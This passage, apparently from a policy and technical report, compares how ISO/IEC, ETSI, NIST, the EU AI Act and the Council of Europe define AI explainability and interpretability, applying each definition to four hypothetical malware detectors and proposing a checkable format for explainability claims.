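A programmer could fix the failure in minutes by making the detector print its three products. The model would stay the same, and analysts who already had the formula would learn nothing new. The "no" is therefore a poor measure of how well people understand this detector. It could still affect a purchase, because a buyer who applied the definition literally would reject the detector that is easiest to read and accept the second one.

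The two definitions conflict even within one document. ETSI reproduces the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of explainability beside its own definition of explicability and calls the two terms interchangeable. Yet with complete documentation and logs, the three-feature sum would be explicable under ETSI's definition but not explainable under the ISO/IEC one.

### Half a million readable weights

The second detector fails Lipton's test of simulating the whole model, because an analyst who read one weight per second would need about 139 hours to read the weights for all 500,000 features. But a single app might have only 60 of those features, and the analyst could look up their weights and add them in a few minutes. A buyer who only wants to check individual alerts may find Lipton's definition too strict.

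Rudin's definition leaves more room for argument. The detector has a constrained form, since it only adds up weighted features, and those features have names. Nadeem and colleagues class linear models as "white-box". But Rudin also wants the constraint to make the model useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of the field, and nobody could compare half a million weights with what analysts know about malware. The verdict therefore depends on what analysts can do with the model. Its developers could make it easier to interpret by penalising the number of features during training.

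The "yes" under ISO/IEC TS 6254 applies only to single alerts, not to patterns across many decisions, which the specification also counts as behaviour.

### Attributions from an opaque network

The network fails Rudin's definition no matter how good its attributions are, because attributions do not make the network itself readable. The language model fails for the same reason, and Nadeem and colleagues classify both kinds of network as opaque.

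Because ISO/IEC 22989 uses the word "influencing", the attributions qualify only if the factors they list influenced the score. SHAP and LIME can identify different factors, as they did on network traffic. A supplier who calls the top features "the important factors" should therefore name the method used and show that it works on this network.

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, a system can also pass by giving a justification instead of a rationale. The listed features are at least present in the app, but harmless messaging apps also commonly send text messages and read contacts, so a list of such features may not be sufficient grounds for choosing "malware". Some alerts would pass and others would not.

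In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms. If a general description of the network's layers were enough, almost any documented network would pass. A stricter reader would want an account of the computation that produced the alert. SHAP does not provide one, because its attributions show how much each input counted but not what the network did with it.

### Reasons written after the answer

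The language model meets the definition in ISO/IEC TS 6254 because ISO/IEC counts justifications as reasons. True statements about premium-rate messages can justify the model's answer even if they had no effect on it.

The strict reading of "causes" ruled out premium-rate numbers as a reason for the three-feature detector's verdict, but it makes little difference for a language model. The model takes the whole app as input, so almost any incriminating fact in the app could lead it to answer "malware".

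The better objection is that most people would take "the reasons for the system's behaviour" to mean the reasons that caused it. On that reading the verdict would be "depends", as it is under ISO/IEC 22989. The specification's own definitions count against that reading, and anyone who claims to follow the specification may rely on them. But the sentence about premium-rate messages could hide a fault, for instance if the model flagged the app because the developer's name resembled a known criminal's.

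The model fails NIST's definition of explainability because its text does not represent the mechanism. It wrote the text after giving its answer, so the text could not have contributed to that answer. A model that wrote out its reasoning first might meet the definition, depending on how much of its computation passed through the text. Under NIST's definition of interpretability, which concerns the meaning of an output, the model does better than the other three detectors because it states what the warning means for the phone's owner. The others leave the analyst to work out that meaning. An experienced analyst can probably do so from the features, but a phone owner may not be able to.

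A supplier who claimed NIST's combined characteristic, "explainable and interpretable", for the language model would be half right.

### Explicability depends on the paperwork

The verdict on all four detectors is "depends" under ETSI's definition because the specification requires documentation and logs, which the offers do not mention. The three-feature sum would qualify under the definition alone, since people can understand its decisions.

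ETSI wants it to be clear where reasoning takes place and what data and algorithm it is based on, which is harder to show for some designs than others. For the three-feature sum, recording a version number and the formula would cover most of this. If the supplier rents the language model from another company, the record would also need to identify the exact model and the instructions it received. The model may choose some of its words at random, so running it again might produce different reasons. An investigator would therefore need the original text as well as the means to repeat the run.

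### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act uses "interpret" and "explanation" in duties owed to different people. A provider develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it professionally. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must describe any ability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output and, where applicable, include information that helps deployers interpret that output.

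Under Article 86, a person may ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

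An ordinary malware detector would probably fall outside both articles. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security system that scores employees could be covered, because Annex III also includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. For example, an employer might use such a system to look for data theft and suspend an employee who received a high score.

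Article 13 requires the provider to help the employer understand what the score means and how far to rely on it. This is closest to NIST's definition of interpretability, or to the ISO/IEC TS 6254 definition with the employer as the audience. Article 13 does not require a model that people can simulate or that Rudin would call interpretable. It somewhat limits misleading explanations, because an employer who misunderstood the basis of a score could hardly use the score appropriately.

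The employee's right under Article 86 concerns the suspension, which may have depended on more than the score. A manager might have ignored the system's main factor, late-night logins, and acted on a large download that a colleague reported. The employee would then need to know what part the score played and what persuaded the manager. Neither the formula nor an attribution could show the manager's reasons. ETSI's kind of account, a record of who decided, when and on what evidence, would be more useful.

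Article 86 also seems to require a rationale, not just a justification. According to the recitals, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. If the explanation cited an allegation that played no part in an employee's suspension, disproving it would not challenge the actual reason for the decision. However, the article sets no measure of faithfulness, so courts may have to decide how accurate an explanation must be.

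The Act uses "transparency" in another sense in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and must mark AI-generated content. A chatbot could meet these duties without explaining its answers.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, changed this. According to the National Law Review, it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The new dates are:

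| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems listed in Annex III, such as those for employment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU product law | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirm these dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also gives them and specifies that they apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 13 is in Section 2, so the employer's provider has until December 2027.

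Article 86 is less straightforward. It belongs to Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the postponement does not cover it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. An employee who asked for an explanation before December 2027 might therefore be told that no system yet counts as high-risk. The employee could reply that lawmakers left Article 86 out of the delay.

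Some systems may never have to meet Article 13. Legal 500 notes that the Act covers systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities.

The recitals of the AI Omnibus attribute the delay partly to the late arrival of harmonised standards, which set out technical ways to meet the law. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the duties it covers. The definition used in a standard could therefore have legal consequences. If a standard accepted justifications as reasons, a system like the fourth detector could pass without any test of faithfulness. Passing would be harder if the standard required explanations to give the factors that had influenced the result.

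### A treaty that reverses NIST's terms

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention's explanatory report treats explainability and interpretability as two aspects of transparency. It defines explainability as the capacity to give sufficiently understandable explanations of why an AI system produces its outputs, subject to technical feasibility and the state of the art. It defines interpretability as the ability to understand how the system makes its predictions or decisions, and adds that this understanding should be available to non-experts as well as experts.

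NIST assigns the same two questions the other way round:

| Source | How did the system decide? | Why did it decide this? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | explainability | interpretability |
| Council of Europe's explanatory report | interpretability | explainability |

ITI, following ISO/IEC 22989, also assigns "why" to explainability. A company working on both sides of the Atlantic could therefore correctly use opposite terms for the same feature. The language model's advice to phone owners would support a claim of interpretability under NIST's definition but not under the Council of Europe's, because the advice does not reveal how the model works. The explanatory report is a guide to the treaty and, unlike the treaty, does not bind governments, so its definitions carry less weight than those in a statute.

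### Governments that left the words undefined

Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) examined how the EU, the US and the UK used the terms in policy in *Explainability in AI Policies*, which predates most of these texts. Smith was one of the two experts who guided the London workshop. The researchers collected official communications, reports, regulations and technical standards from 2018 onwards, using the latest versions. They left out passages in which "explanation" meant one person justifying business conduct to another. They then identified common themes and compared them with research on algorithms, human–computer interaction and ethics to find gaps.

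Most of the documents did not clearly define explainability, its types or its purpose for different stakeholders. Many also used "AI", "machine learning" or "automated decision-making" without making clear which technology they covered. "End-users" could mean either the people who operate a system or anyone who receives an explanation, including auditors and people affected by a decision. Whether anyone owed the employee in the example an explanation could depend on which meaning was used.

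Nannini and colleagues praised a 2020 guide by Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute as the first comprehensive government report on explaining AI decisions. They considered NIST's framework too coarse, although it drew on detailed research. Their account of that research swaps the numbers of NIST's two reports.

They also explained why vagueness could suit companies. If the law leaves the form of an explanation to the provider, an uninterested provider can choose the cheapest one, or describe only the parts of the system that look good. They called this a risk of "ethics washing". They read policy texts, many of them drafts, so their evidence shows that the texts allowed this behaviour but doesn't show how often it happened.

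Several of the gaps have since narrowed. In 2022 a committee of the European Parliament proposed a right to an explanation, but Nannini and colleagues found that the text EU governments agreed that November did not include it. The final Act restored such a right in Article 86. The researchers also expected ISO/IEC's specification on explainability in 2024, and it appeared in September 2025. ISO followed in November with a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the taxonomy covers information including a system's intended purposes, limitations and logging, and provides a vocabulary without prescribing how to implement it.

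NIST is revising its framework, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). It has also drafted templates for public documentation of AI systems. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST accepted comments on them until 16 September 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew the proposed EU directive on AI liability, which Nannini and colleagues had counted as part of a possible legal baseline.

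In 2023, a company that wanted an official definition had few to choose from. By 2026, it could pick the one that suited its product, as the four detectors show. Nannini and colleagues had asked for precise definitions in each document. Several documents now have them, but these definitions do not help a buyer who sees only the word "explainable" in a brochure.

### What a claim should state

A specification or paper can make its claim checkable by stating five things. It should also name the document and year of any definition it borrows. For the network with attributions, the claim might read like this, with invented figures:

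| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Single alerts from version 4.2 of the detector |
| Recipient | The company's malware analysts, and nobody outside the company |
| Question answered | Which three features raised this app's score most? |
| Faithfulness required | Each named feature raised the score; their order may be approximate |
| Evidence | A removal test on 500 alerts and a trial with 40 analysts |

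An explanation could cover the whole model, a group of decisions or the record of an action. The choice matters under Article 86 of the EU AI Act because the decision a person wants explained may include human steps. How much knowledge the explanation can assume depends on who receives it. In security, a claim that a system is explainable should also state who must not receive the explanation.

Writing out the question an explanation answers avoids the conflict between the NIST and Council of Europe definitions, because readers do not have to know which word means "how" and which means "why". It also limits what is claimed, since an answer to "Which features raised the score?" does not establish that the app is harmful or that an attacker could not evade the detector.

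How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. For the language model, a supplier could honestly claim to provide "true facts about the app that support the decision, which may not have influenced it". That might be enough for an analyst writing to an app's developer, but it would not be enough for an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

The evidence has to match the rest of the claim. In the removal test, the testers could delete the three named features from each app and check whether every deletion lowered the score. If the score stayed the same for 100 of the 500 alerts, the faithfulness claim would be false for those alerts. The trial would have to test the analysts separately. For example, half of them could sort alerts with the attributions and half without, and the testers could count the false alarms each group dismissed and the attacks it missed.
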